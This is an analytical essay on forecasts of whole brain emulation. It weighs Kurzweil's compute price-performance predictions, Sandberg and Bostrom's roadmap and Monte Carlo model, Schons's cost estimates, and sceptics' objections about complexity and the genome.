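Kurzweil's hardware forecast of 10¹⁶ operations a second for $1,000 is easy to check. The table takes the prices and speeds of three processors from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an online post about whether the trend is accelerating. Nvidia's RTX 4090, launched in 2022, is a graphics card for home computers, and its H100 is a data-centre chip for AI. The last column shows how many times faster each processor would have to be, at the same price, to meet the forecast.

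| Processor | Price | Precision | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | $1,600 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 194 times |
| H100 | $30,603 | 16-bit | 6.5 × 10¹³ | 155 times |
| H100 | $30,603 | 8-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 77 times |
| TPU v5e | $4,730 (estimate) | 8-bit integers | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 120 times |

The post labels the RTX 4090's speed as 8-bit, but the number matches the card's 32-bit rate. The H100 speeds apply only when half the numbers in certain calculations are zeros that the chip can skip. Otherwise, the H100's shortfalls double. All the figures are peak speeds, and real programs usually run well below them because of limits on memory and communication between chips.

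Precision is how many binary digits a chip uses for each number. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take at most 256 different values. Chips handle short numbers faster, so a series that moves from long numbers to short ones shows a larger gain than one that keeps precision fixed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds throughout to avoid this problem.

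Kurzweil could fairly ask for the 8-bit comparison, because in 2001 he assumed that brain models would run on specialised calculations costing at most a hundredth as much as ordinary ones, and modern AI chips are roughly that kind of hardware. Even on that comparison, all three processors, which went on sale after 2020, fall far short of the target. His own chart shows the TPU at 130 billion calculations per dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, and his 2023 date required almost eighty times as many.

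But the forecast looks much better if the brain needs only 10¹⁴ calculations a second, the lower figure that Kurzweil adopted in 2024. In that case, $1,000 of computing matched a brain in about 2023, only three years late, because the lower requirement almost exactly makes up for the slower hardware. The original forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second was still wrong, so changing the target makes the record look better than that forecast deserves.

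Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew by about 49 percent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. The measure accounts for numerical precision as well as speed, so a chip can't score higher simply by using shorter numbers. The average weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so it mostly reflects Nvidia's expensive data-centre chips. The data cover only three years, which is too short a period to establish a trend for decades.

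The next table starts from Kurzweil's 2023 value of 1.3 × 10¹⁴ and shows when $1,000 of computing would reach his two higher figures at different doubling times.

| Doubling time | 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 10¹⁹ for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Kurzweil in 2005) | 2029 | 2039 |
| 16 months (Kurzweil in 2024) | 2031 | 2045 |
| 1.7 years (Epoch AI) | 2034 | 2051 |
| 2.5 years | 2039 | 2064 |

The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* is more pessimistic, predicting that $1,000 will most likely buy between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2045, and perhaps 10¹⁹ at most. Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling time would give 10¹⁹. The essay's likely range implies a doubling time of 3.5 to 7.5 years, far longer than Epoch AI's recent figure, and the essay doesn't explain why the trend should slow so much.

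The $1,000 price does not determine when the first emulation could run, because a laboratory with a billion dollars to spend can buy a million times as much computing. That equals about twenty doublings, or 34 years of progress at Epoch AI's rate. The $1,000 price matters more for when emulations might become common.

### Did he choose the data to fit?

*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objects that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked his examples and ignores the many technologies that don't improve exponentially. Transport is one of these, and *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that the fastest mode of travel has hardly sped up in the seventy years since the first passenger jets. It also points out that US productivity rose by 112 percent between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019. If the economy were accelerating, productivity should have risen more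 in the later period.

Kurzweil responded in 2005 by using other people's data. He took fifteen lists of important events in the history of life and technology, from sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and plotted the time between events against how long ago they happened. With both axes logarithmic, the points fell roughly on a straight line, with the time between events shrinking toward the present. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, had grouped the events into 28 milestones, and these followed the same line.

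This doesn't settle the matter, because everyone who compiled a list lived recently, and people divide recent history more finely than the distant past. A list that gives the last century as much attention as the previous thousand years will seem to show acceleration whether or not there was any. A chart that runs from the first cells to the World Wide Web is also little help in predicting the price of processors.

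Independent records of computing are better evidence. They also show prolonged exponential growth, so Kurzweil's choice of data doesn't seem to have created the trend, but the growth is slower than he expected. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* put the doubling time at 3.7 years for hardware near the top of the range in value for money, with no sign of slowing by early 2017. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found 2.46 years for graphics processors in general and 2.07 for those used in machine learning. The methods and hardware differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but none is close to one year.

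### When an S-curve has no successor

According to doc.surf's *Technological singularity*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, observe that improvement in a technology usually speeds up and then levels off. Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm levels off, so the disagreement is about whether another will always be ready to replace it.

Modis's conclusion from his milestones is almost the opposite of Kurzweil's. He treats the growth of complexity as one large S-curve now near its midpoint, which would mean that major changes will soon start to become less frequent. The first half of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so past data can't easily show who is right.

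Kurzweil replies that the usual examples of growth hitting a limit don't apply. Rabbits brought to Australia multiply until they run out of food and space, but he thinks technological progress depends on better tools and human ingenuity, which don't run out in the same way. Matter and energy do limit computing, but he calculates that nobody will approach that limit this century. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he stresses that four paradigms came before Moore's law.

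The four past changes of computing paradigm are weak evidence that there will be a fifth. All of them happened by the 1960s, and the newest chips in Kurzweil's 2024 series are still silicon integrated circuits, which nanotube computers have not replaced. Engineers have kept prices falling by other means, including chips specialised for AI, so growth has continued without the change of paradigm he expected. This may mean that his theory is too rigid, or that integrated circuits had more room for improvement than he thought. It doesn't show what will happen when they can't be improved any further.

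Gains in energy efficiency have already slowed. AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* estimates that computing per watt doubled every 1.5 years from 1945 to 2000 but only about every 2.5 years by 2015. The purchase price of hardware doesn't include electricity, so the cost of running an emulation continuously might fall more slowly than the price-performance series suggests.

This objection matters more for the higher target. Reaching 10¹⁶ for $1,000 from the 2023 level takes six or seven more doublings, which improvements to existing chips might plausibly provide. Reaching 10¹⁹ takes sixteen, which would depend much more heavily on a successor to those chips.

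### Is growth faster than exponential?

Kurzweil's early dates depend on computing per dollar doubling at ever shorter intervals. He told the Computer History Museum that it had improved a billionfold since he was a student at MIT in the late 1960s, and would do so again in 25 years. A billionfold gain is thirty doublings, so repeating it in 25 years would require a doubling every ten months. At the rate he now gives, a doubling every sixteen months, computing per dollar would improve about 440,000-fold in that time.

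Long historical series give Kurzweil some support. Béla Nagy and colleagues argued in 2011 that information technologies had improved faster than exponentially over the long run. The economist William Nordhaus, whose 2001 series on computing costs is reproduced in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, also found much faster progress in the later twentieth century than before. But he found a sharp break around the Second World War, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. A single jump to a faster trend can make a long series bend upwards even if the growth rate isn't rising continuously, and it gives no reason to expect another rise.

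Recent evidence is against continuous acceleration. By Kurzweil's formula, price-performance should have been doubling every eleven months by 2023, but no measurement since 2005, including his own, comes near that rate. Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years is shorter than its earlier figures, but the difference may reflect which chips it includes and how it weights them.

In 2001 Kurzweil emphasised that the points on his logarithmic chart did not form a straight line, but in the 2024 book he describes the trend as a "roughly straight line", which means ordinary exponential growth. In 2005 he forecast that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s. If each doubling continues to take sixteen months, that will happen in about 2076. He still dates the Singularity to 2045, and now describes it as the point when people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by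 connecting their brains to computers.

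## The engineering case for emulation within decades

Kurzweil's dates for brain models depend on how quickly people come to understand the brain, which has no unit of measurement. Sandberg and Bostrom avoid part of this problem by arguing that emulation requires relatively little understanding. People who write console emulators don't need to know how individual games work, because the games will run if the emulator reproduces the console's basic operations correctly. Similarly, engineers could emulate a brain if they had a complete database of its parts and the local rules for how each part responds to the others.

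For example, rhythmic firing across many neurons may help the brain combine separate features into one concept. If it does, a model with the right neurons and connections will produce the rhythms even if its builders don't know about them. Sandberg and Bostrom don't claim that engineers could manage with no understanding of the brain, since somebody still has to decide which details to record and recognise normal brain activity when the model produces it.

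### Scanning, translation and simulation

Their roadmap came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007. It divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning means preserving a brain, cutting it into pieces that microscopes can handle, and imaging them finely enough to show the smallest structures that matter. In translation, software turns the images into a model by correcting distortions, tracing the cells, finding the synapses and estimating properties such as their strength. Simulation means running the model on a computer with enough memory and speed, connected to a virtual or robotic body. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), which asks whether emulation is plausible by 2063, counts simulating the body and its surroundings as a separate technology. Sandberg and Bostrom don't expect that part to delay emulation.

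Dividing the work lets people measure and improve each part. A laboratory can report its microscope's resolution and how much tissue it images in a day. It can also test its tracing software on artificial images of an invented network, where it already knows the right answer. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted this with AI, where they saw no clear way to measure the distance to success.

Once the parts work together automatically on small samples, engineers would move from invertebrates to mice, then to larger mammals and people. The roadmap suggests training an invertebrate before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation gives the trained response. If it did, that would show the scan had captured something the animal had learned, and not just the usual layout of its species' brain. Nobody has done this yet. The fruit fly model by Shiu and colleagues, one of the most advanced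 so far, doesn't learn.

The technologies needed for emulation are unlikely to progress at the same rate. Computers improve because people buy them for other purposes, and microscopes improve through other kinds of research. But hardly anyone outside the field needs to process a whole brain's worth of tissue or work out a neuron's electrical behaviour from an image of it. Sandberg and Bostrom say such tasks need the most support and are the hardest to forecast.

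### What has to be true

The roadmap lists its main assumptions, following the computer scientist Nick Szabo's advice that designers of an untested technology should say what they are unsure of and how to test it. They are:

- Computability: a computer can calculate what the brain does, or anything it can't calculate makes no difference to behaviour.
- Non-organicism: it is enough to know the parts and how they interact, without understanding the whole.
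- Scale separation: at some level of detail between atoms and the whole brain, finer details stop mattering.
- Component tractability: scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately.
- Simulation tractability: people can build a computer that runs the model.
- Brain-centredness: accurate behaviour requires modelling the brain and some of the body, but not all of it.

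The assumption about scale separation matters most because it determines what to scan and how much computing power is needed. Scale separation lets an emulator represent an ordinary computer chip's ones and zeros without tracking its electrons, since small variations in current don't change a one into a zero. Turbulent fluids lack this property because small eddies affect large ones, so a model that leaves out the small eddies becomes inaccurate. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence in this respect.

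*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* leaves open how much detail an emulation needs. It cites an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. This suggests that a model can't safely average over large groups of neurons, but it doesn't show whether the molecules inside each neuron matter. In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants chose levels 4 to 6 on an eleven-level scale of detail. Level 4 uses simple spiking neurons, level 5 adds detailed electrical behaviour, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals within each part of a cell. The roadmap's forecast depends on this poll, which is weak evidence because it covered only a few interested experts. The roadmap concludes that if detailed electrical models are enough, computers should be able to run a human emulation before mid-century.

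### Sandberg's model of arrival dates

Six years after the roadmap, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how likely emulation is to arrive by various dates. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how often each result occurs. In each run, Sandberg's program does the following:

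1. It draws a level of detail from a bell curve centred on detailed electrical models, with a spread of one level on the roadmap's scale.
2. It converts that level into the computing speed required, C.
3. It draws a budget for hardware, B, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
4. It resamples historical data on computing prices and fits an S-curve, M(t), for the computing speed that a dollar buys in year t. Hardware is ready when M(t) × B reaches C.
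5. It draws a date within the next thirty years for the start of large-scale research on scanning.
6. It draws the time from that start to a successful scan from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, turning negative values positive.
7. It draws the time from the same start until neuroscientists can turn scans into working models, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

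The arrival date is the latest of the three results:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Suppose a run requires a detailed electrical model, which the roadmap puts at 10²² FLOP/s, and has a budget of $30 million. It then needs about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per dollar. Starting from Kurzweil's 2023 figure of 1.3 × 10¹¹ and using Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years, the hardware is ready in about 2042. (Sandberg used older price data, so this only illustrates the method.) If research starts in 2035, scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience takes 28, the scan is ready in 2047, but the emulation has to wait until 2063 for the knowledge to use it.

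Sandberg ran 100,000 such scenarios. If emulation ever arrives, the model gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2064. A quarter of the successful runs finish by 2053 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4 percent finish before 2040.

The condition "if it ever arrives" excludes the 20 percent of runs in which computers never become powerful enough. Including those runs lowers the probability of emulation by 2064 to about 40 percent. That figure still assumes that brains are computable and that scans contain the necessary information. Sandberg doesn't put a probability on either assumption, so the model gives no overall chance of success.

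The economist Robin Hanson, who attended the Oxford workshop, criticises an earlier version of the model on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The model's S-curves imply that computing will soon permanently stop getting cheaper, which he finds very implausible, especially if artificial computing remains more expensive than growing a brain. He also objects that the money available for a project never grows in the model, even though the economy presumably will.

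Sandberg's later version includes an exponential fit with no ceiling. One might expect this to bring the date forward, but it does the opposite:

| Price data and curve | Runs that never get enough computing | First quarter of successes by | Median | Three quarters by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, S-curve | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| Nordhaus's data, S-curve | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
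| Exponential, no ceiling | none | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

The exponential curve gives later dates because it follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000. Changing the curve moves the median by 51 years, which seems to contradict Sandberg's claim that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically".

The exponential version now looks too pessimistic about hardware. In the example above, the computing power is available in about 2042, and a doubling time of 2.5 years would delay it only to about 2051. But when hardware arrives early, the result depends more on scanning and neuroscience, and Sandberg's inputs for those are his own guesses. He considers neuroscience the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can tell which past projects resemble it until much of the work is done. The start date is also uncertain. In 2025 Schons was still calling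 for the shift to industrial-scale research that Sandberg's model allows from 2014 onwards. If that shift hasn't happened yet, the earliest start dates are no longer possible, which moves the distribution later.

The model is more useful for comparing the ways emulation might arrive. Hardware is the last part to be ready in 56 percent of runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. If hardware comes last, people should get plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals will work first. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, when computers are already fast enough to run many copies. Electricity could still limit the use of emulations. In most runs, an emulation needs far more power than a biological brain, and in some it needs more than the world's current electricity production. The model's dates don't take this power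 demand into account.

### What has improved since 2008

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles to emulation were computing power and money for large scanning facilities. Zanichelli and colleagues now think the main shortage is data.

They find large improvements in all parts of the work. Electrodes that recorded a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 now record several thousand. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, used to record a few thousand neurons and now records about a million in the mouse cortex and nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. Data flow, which depends on both the number of neurons and the speed of recording, has grown about a hundredfold. Mapping a neuron's connections has become far cheaper. One graphics processor can now run a simple model of an entire insect nervous system.

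No method yet records at least 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once while picking out individual spikes. Researchers rarely have both wiring and activity data from the same animal, and the wiring maps usually lack information about the molecules at each synapse. Recording more activity won't fully determine a model's settings, because different settings can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, experimenters need to switch chosen neurons on or off and see how the others respond.

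The worm is the best evidence that hardware isn't the main obstacle. Schons writes in an essay for Asimov Press that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, while the worm has only about 300, yet there is still no accurate worm emulation. Fast computers are therefore not enough, but more data might not be either, because the models might also be leaving out something important. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details are necessary. Hardware still matters for mammals, though memory and communication between chips now limit models more than processing speed does.

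Their strategy has two parts. The first is to collect as much detail as possible on worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, recording activity, wiring and molecules in the same individuals, so that researchers can find out by experiment which details a model needs. The second is to develop technology for mammals, including cheaper wiring maps, computers with faster access to memory, and ways of inferring a neuron's activity from its structure when nobody can record it. This order seems sensible, because mistakes cost much less in a fly than in a mouse. But a level of detail that suffices for a fly may not suffice for a person, and Schons himself calls generalising from millimetre-sized animals to larger brains speculative.

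The field is also tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work in it, or at most 5,000 including those in overlapping areas. Schons notes that the Human Genome Project involved thousands of scientists. He proposes a central "brain fab" where one organisation would record, scan and model brains on an industrial scale. More money might therefore speed up progress considerably, but low funding has also left fairly basic work undone. The 2008 roadmap noted that scientists lacked detailed electrical recordings from worm neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) still lists filling this gap among projects for funders with about $1 million or more.

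### Schons's dates and costs

In a 2026 essay, Schons gives estimates for three sizes of brain. He calls the estimates optimistic and bases them on technological trends and interviews with experts rather than on a formal model.

| Brain | First convincing emulation | Cost | How far off the estimate could easily be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | in 3 to 8 years (2029 to 2034) | about $100 million | not given |
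| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion | 10 times the cost, 10 years later |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

The estimates for mice and humans assume that the fly or fish emulation succeeds. His central date for humans is before 2053, the year by which only a quarter of the successful runs in Sandberg's main version have finished, but his margin of error extends to almost 2100. The Allen Institute says only that human emulation "might happen in our lifetime". Anton Arkhipov, who leads the institute's work on mouse brain models, co-wrote the 2025 report, so this isn't independent support.

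Schons's estimate of "tens of billions" of dollars for an entire human emulation looks low. He estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, even if software does nearly all the proofreading. Prices would have to fall further, or the project would need some of his tenfold margin.

The date also depends on an unproven technique. Schons expects that, on current trends, recording every neuron in a human brain is centuries away, if it is possible at all. Emulating a human brain by the late 2040s would therefore require inferring most neurons' activity from scans of dead tissue, an approach he calls speculative. He doesn't expect AI to shorten the schedule much. Software can trace neurons faster, but the work has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many involve handling tissue, where chemistry limits the speed.

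It is unclear how far the estimates cover learning. Schons says that any viable emulation must include the way activity changes the brain's wiring, but he gives no separate cost or date for working out how those changes happen. His $100 million estimate for a small animal would leave room to study them, along with hormones and non-neuronal cells. If that research goes slowly, the first models might behave realistically for a short time but be unable to learn as the animal does.

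None of the dates is for emulating a particular person's brain. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many people because they won't get enough from one, so the first human emulation would be of a generic brain, without any individual's memories or personality. He gives no date or cost for an emulation that preserves a person's memories and personality.

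## The sceptical case

Forecasts like Schons's and Kurzweil's treat emulating the brain as a large task that gets easier as tools improve. The best-known sceptics think that research also keeps revealing more that an emulation would have to include. Most of their arguments date from 2008 to 2011, a few years after *The Singularity Is Near* came out, and later developments have weakened some of them.

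### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and the Allen Institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review in 2011. They argue that a machine with human abilities needs the right software as well as better computers, and that nobody can write that software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, which has barely begun. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they expect that neither duplicating a brain nor building something equivalent from scratch will work by 2045.

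Allen and Greaves call the main obstacle the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories get more complicated. A computer's memory has billions of identical transistors in regular rows, but Allen and Greaves say evolution and the environment have refined every circuit in the brain individually, so a closer look reveals more variation. In a passage quoted in *The Complexity Brake*, they write that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

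Sceptics also think that discoveries don't arrive on schedule. Extracts in *Existential risk from AI* describe slow laboratory work, unpredictable insights and occasional new theories that make scientists reconsider what they thought was settled. One of their examples is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in a synapse's strength after heavy use. Nobody could have predicted from a trend curve when it would be discovered.

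Steven Novella, a neurologist, made a similar point in 2010 in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*. The last tenth of a genome takes about as much work to sequence as the first, so faster machines speed up the whole job. In other fields, he suggests, each 1 percent improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before. These figures are illustrative, but if tools double in power every sixteen months, they become ten times as powerful in about four and a half years. Each further 1 percent would take another four and a half years, for as long as the doubling continued. Understanding would grow only linearly while tools improved exponentially, so the complexity brake could apply even if Kurzweil is right about hardware.

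Novella's example was speech recognition, one of Kurzweil's own fields, where accuracy had almost stopped improving. Accuracy improved a great deal in the following decade, after engineers adopted deep neural networks. Either side could cite this, since Kurzweil expects new methods to replace exhausted ones, and Allen and Greaves expect breakthroughs to be unpredictable.

Large language models are a stronger objection to Allen and Greaves's argument, because engineers built them without the deep understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves considered necessary. This weakens their case against human-level AI, but it doesn't show that brain science has sped up.

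Kurzweil replied within about a week. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complains that Allen appears not to have read his book. The longer extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) include his answer to the objection that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. He says the overall trend in technology is predictable even though individual projects are not, just as a gas obeys the laws of thermodynamics even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. This is a reasonable defence of the price trend, which combines the results of many projects. It works less well for neuroscience, where a few discoveries might matter more than all the others.

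Kurzweil also says that Allen misunderstands his plan. He wants scientists to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, then use what they learn to design AI, rather than simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. But this plan depends on understanding the brain, which is what a complexity brake would slow down.

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), Cannon defends the Singularity in nearly the opposite way. He argues that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand, which is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's view. Allen and Greaves's article answers this with an analogy, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses. They say that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. A supporter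 of emulation could respond that a computer can work out the flight from accurate models of the muscles, feathers and air. That is true, but the models must be very good, and neuroscientists still lack detailed electrical recordings even from most of the worm's neurons.

AI Impacts concludes that Allen doesn't give enough evidence to settle the question, because he never measures how fast brain science is progressing or how far it has to go. Kurzweil doesn't either. A thought experiment in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* shows how much this matters. Suppose neuroscientists now know 0.1 percent of what there is to know about the brain, and will know all of it in 200 years. Their knowledge has to grow a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings, or one every twenty years. If it doubled every year, as Kurzweil claims brain-scanning data does, they would finish in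 about ten years.

### What the genome can specify

Kurzweil also rejects Allen and Greaves's claim that evolution has shaped each circuit separately. He says describing such a design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold. His estimate is about right for a full wiring list. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing the targets of 100 trillion connections would take about 450 trillion bytes.

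He had used the genome in the same way in a 2010 talk, which started a public argument with the biologist PZ Myers. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reports the calculation:

- The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits or 750 million bytes. (Kurzweil says about 800 million.)
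- Much of the genome is repetitive, so he thinks lossless compression could reduce it to about 50 million bytes.
- About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
- At 25 bytes a line, this comes to a million lines of code.

The wiring list would be 18 million times as long as this program. Kurzweil concludes that the genome must describe a few patterns that the brain repeats many times. He says the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated one about a billion times. His 2012 book lowers the cortex figure to 300 million. The compression step is doubtful, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, because the wiring list would still be 600,000 times as long as the whole uncompressed genome.

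Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, replies that the genome is only data, and that the program is the development of the organism. Cells switch genes on and off in response to their neighbours, their surroundings and their own history. He gives the example of RHEB, a brain protein of 184 amino acids, which by his reckoning Kurzweil would compress to about 12 bytes. Biologists discovered by experiment that RHEB has opposite effects on two protein complexes, which they couldn't have worked out from the sequence alone. Myers thinks deriving a brain from the genome would require simulating all of development.

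Myers added that scientists couldn't yet even predict how a protein folds from its sequence. That claim is out of date, because DeepMind's AlphaFold program has predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately since 2020. But scientists can't work out everything a protein does in a cell from its shape alone. Myers also predicted, correctly, that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive a complete description of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence.

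Kurzweil then clarified that he had said people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one, and that he had never proposed using the genome to reverse-engineer the brain. He had cited the genome only as evidence that the brain's design is simpler than many people think. In the version that Novella quotes, the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment".

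Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answers that his main complaint had always been Kurzweil's failure to say how much people know now, how much they need to know and how quickly they are learning it, rather than the date. He also rejects the argument from information theory, because development adds information to the seed it starts from. He compares Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel chip and announces that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

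Kurzweil's argument is better than Myers allows. One standard measure of information is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi, and by this measure the digits contain no more information than the code. Similarly, interactions between cells don't add information if they follow fixed rules. Any information beyond what the genome contains has to come from elsewhere, such as chance events, the contents of the egg cell or the outside world.

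But the shortest description may not help an engineer. The code for pi is useful because a computer can run it. To run a genome, a computer would have to simulate how cells divide, move and grow fibres, which Myers says Kurzweil ignores. A program's length is also a poor guide to how long it takes to find, and even if a million lines were enough, nobody knows what those lines would be.

Novella objects that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, and depth perception requires seeing with both eyes. The motor system needs to work against gravity, and language areas need exposure to language. The genome gives rules for development, but the result depends on input from the body and the senses.

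Kurzweil's limit therefore applies best to the features that newborn brains share. A baby has received some input in the womb, and chance has already made its wiring unique, but it has learned little compared with an adult. The inherited plan must be far shorter than a list of the brain's connections.

The genome's size doesn't limit how much information an adult's brain can hold. In Moravec's calculation, one retina makes 10 million detections a second. At one bit each, that amounts to 25 million bytes in twenty seconds, which equals Kurzweil's figure for the brain's entire design. People forget most of what they see, but what they keep over a lifetime could easily exceed what the genome contributed. Kurzweil accepts that experience matters. According to Ganapati, he says that even a perfect brain simulation would do nothing until someone trained it.

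His argument is therefore some reason to hope that engineers could design a machine that learns like a child, but it doesn't help anyone copy a particular adult. Myers points out that pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex, share a recognisable shape but are each "as unique as a snowflake", and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. To copy a person, engineers would have to measure those differences, whereas for a generic brain they might generate plausible ones at random and let training refine them.

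Novella similarly argues that each copy of a module has its own meaningful connections to the rest of the brain and the body, so a description of one module plus an instruction to repeat it would leave a lot out. He accepts that parts of the visual cortex are fairly regular, with neurons arranged in a grid that matches the field of view, but he considers them the easiest case. Nobody knows how a pattern of connections represents a word, its spelling and the memories attached to it.

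### The neuroscientists' doubts

In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan collected neuroscientists' objections to the Singularity in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, an article for IEEE Spectrum. One objection is that nobody knows the neural code, the rules by which patterns of spikes represent information. Without those rules, even a perfect recording of every spike in a person's brain wouldn't reveal what the person was thinking. Brains also differ, so rules learned from one person might not work for another. Gerald Edelman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies before turning to the brain, adds that the same stimulus never evokes the same signals twice.

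Model builders could copy the neural code without understanding it, but they would have to know which features of neural activity carry information. An emulation has to reproduce the exact timing of spikes if that timing carries information, but it can be much cruder if only their average rate matters. Until neuroscientists know more about the code, model builders will find it hard to tell which errors are harmless.

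Edelman's observation makes the code harder to read, but it may make emulation easier. If a person recognises a friend every time, even though the signals differ, recognition can't depend on one exact pattern. An emulation would only have to stay within the brain's normal variation, which is the standard Sandberg and Bostrom propose. But some of that variation comes from attention, tiredness and whatever the person was just doing, rather than from noise, and a good model would have to reproduce those effects.

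Steven Rose, a neurobiologist at the Open University, goes further in Horgan's article. He rejects the premise that a computer can encode the brain's software, and suspects that computation also happens at scales above and below neurons and synapses, through genetic, hormonal and other processes. Dennis Bray, a Cambridge scientist, made a related argument at a Singularity Summit. According to SmartData Collective, he spent half an hour explaining how a single cell works and what remains unknown about it, and the brain has 100 billion neurons.

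If Rose is right about where computation happens, engineers can add those processes to the model. Hormones should take fairly little computation to include, because they act slowly and spread widely, so the model can use one concentration for many cells. Gene activity inside every neuron would take far more, and the scan would have to record molecules as well as wiring. This could delay emulation by decades. But having more processes to model doesn't imply Rose's stronger conclusion that no computer could encode the brain's software.

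The fruit fly model by Shiu and colleagues is some evidence that an emulation doesn't need all this detail. It has no hormones or gene activity, yet it correctly predicted neurons that help start feeding. But feeding movements take place within seconds, and the model wasn't built to explain why a hungry fly behaves differently from a full one, where hormones would matter more.

### Late, very late or never

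These sceptics disagree about how long emulation will take and whether it is possible. Allen and Greaves accept that the Singularity might happen one day but think it will take "a very long time". Novella expects people to build an artificial brain eventually but declines to guess when. Rose doubts that emulation is possible.

To argue that emulation will miss a particular date, a sceptic only has to show that one necessary step won't be finished in time. This is easy for Kurzweil's 2005 forecast that we would understand all the brain's regions in detail within two decades, since nobody does yet. His clarified forecast, that we will understand the basic principles by about 2030, is harder to test. Novella complains that it is worded vaguely enough for Kurzweil to declare victory at any point. Schons's forecast for the late 2040s will be easier to judge after 2034, the latest year in which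 he expects a convincing fly or fish emulation.

Evidence that a step is missing can also go out of date. In 2010 a sceptic could point out that no existing computer could run a model of the whole human cortex. Ganapati reports that IBM's Dharmendra Modha estimated this would take at least 36.8 quadrillion operations a second. By 2023, the supercomputer Frontier was roughly 30 times as fast.

The claim that emulation won't happen this century needs much stronger support, because it is a forecast about the next 74 years. A list of unsolved problems isn't enough, since many could be solved in that time. In 1952, 74 years ago, nobody had built an integrated circuit or worked out the structure of DNA. A sceptic would need measurements of the complexity brake, such as records showing that each improvement in worm models costs more than the last and that costs rise faster than tools improve. Nobody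 seems to have collected such records. Expert opinion provides some support. *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* mentions that Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for research on memory, thinks it will take about a century just to understand memory. But copying a memory might not require understanding how memory works.

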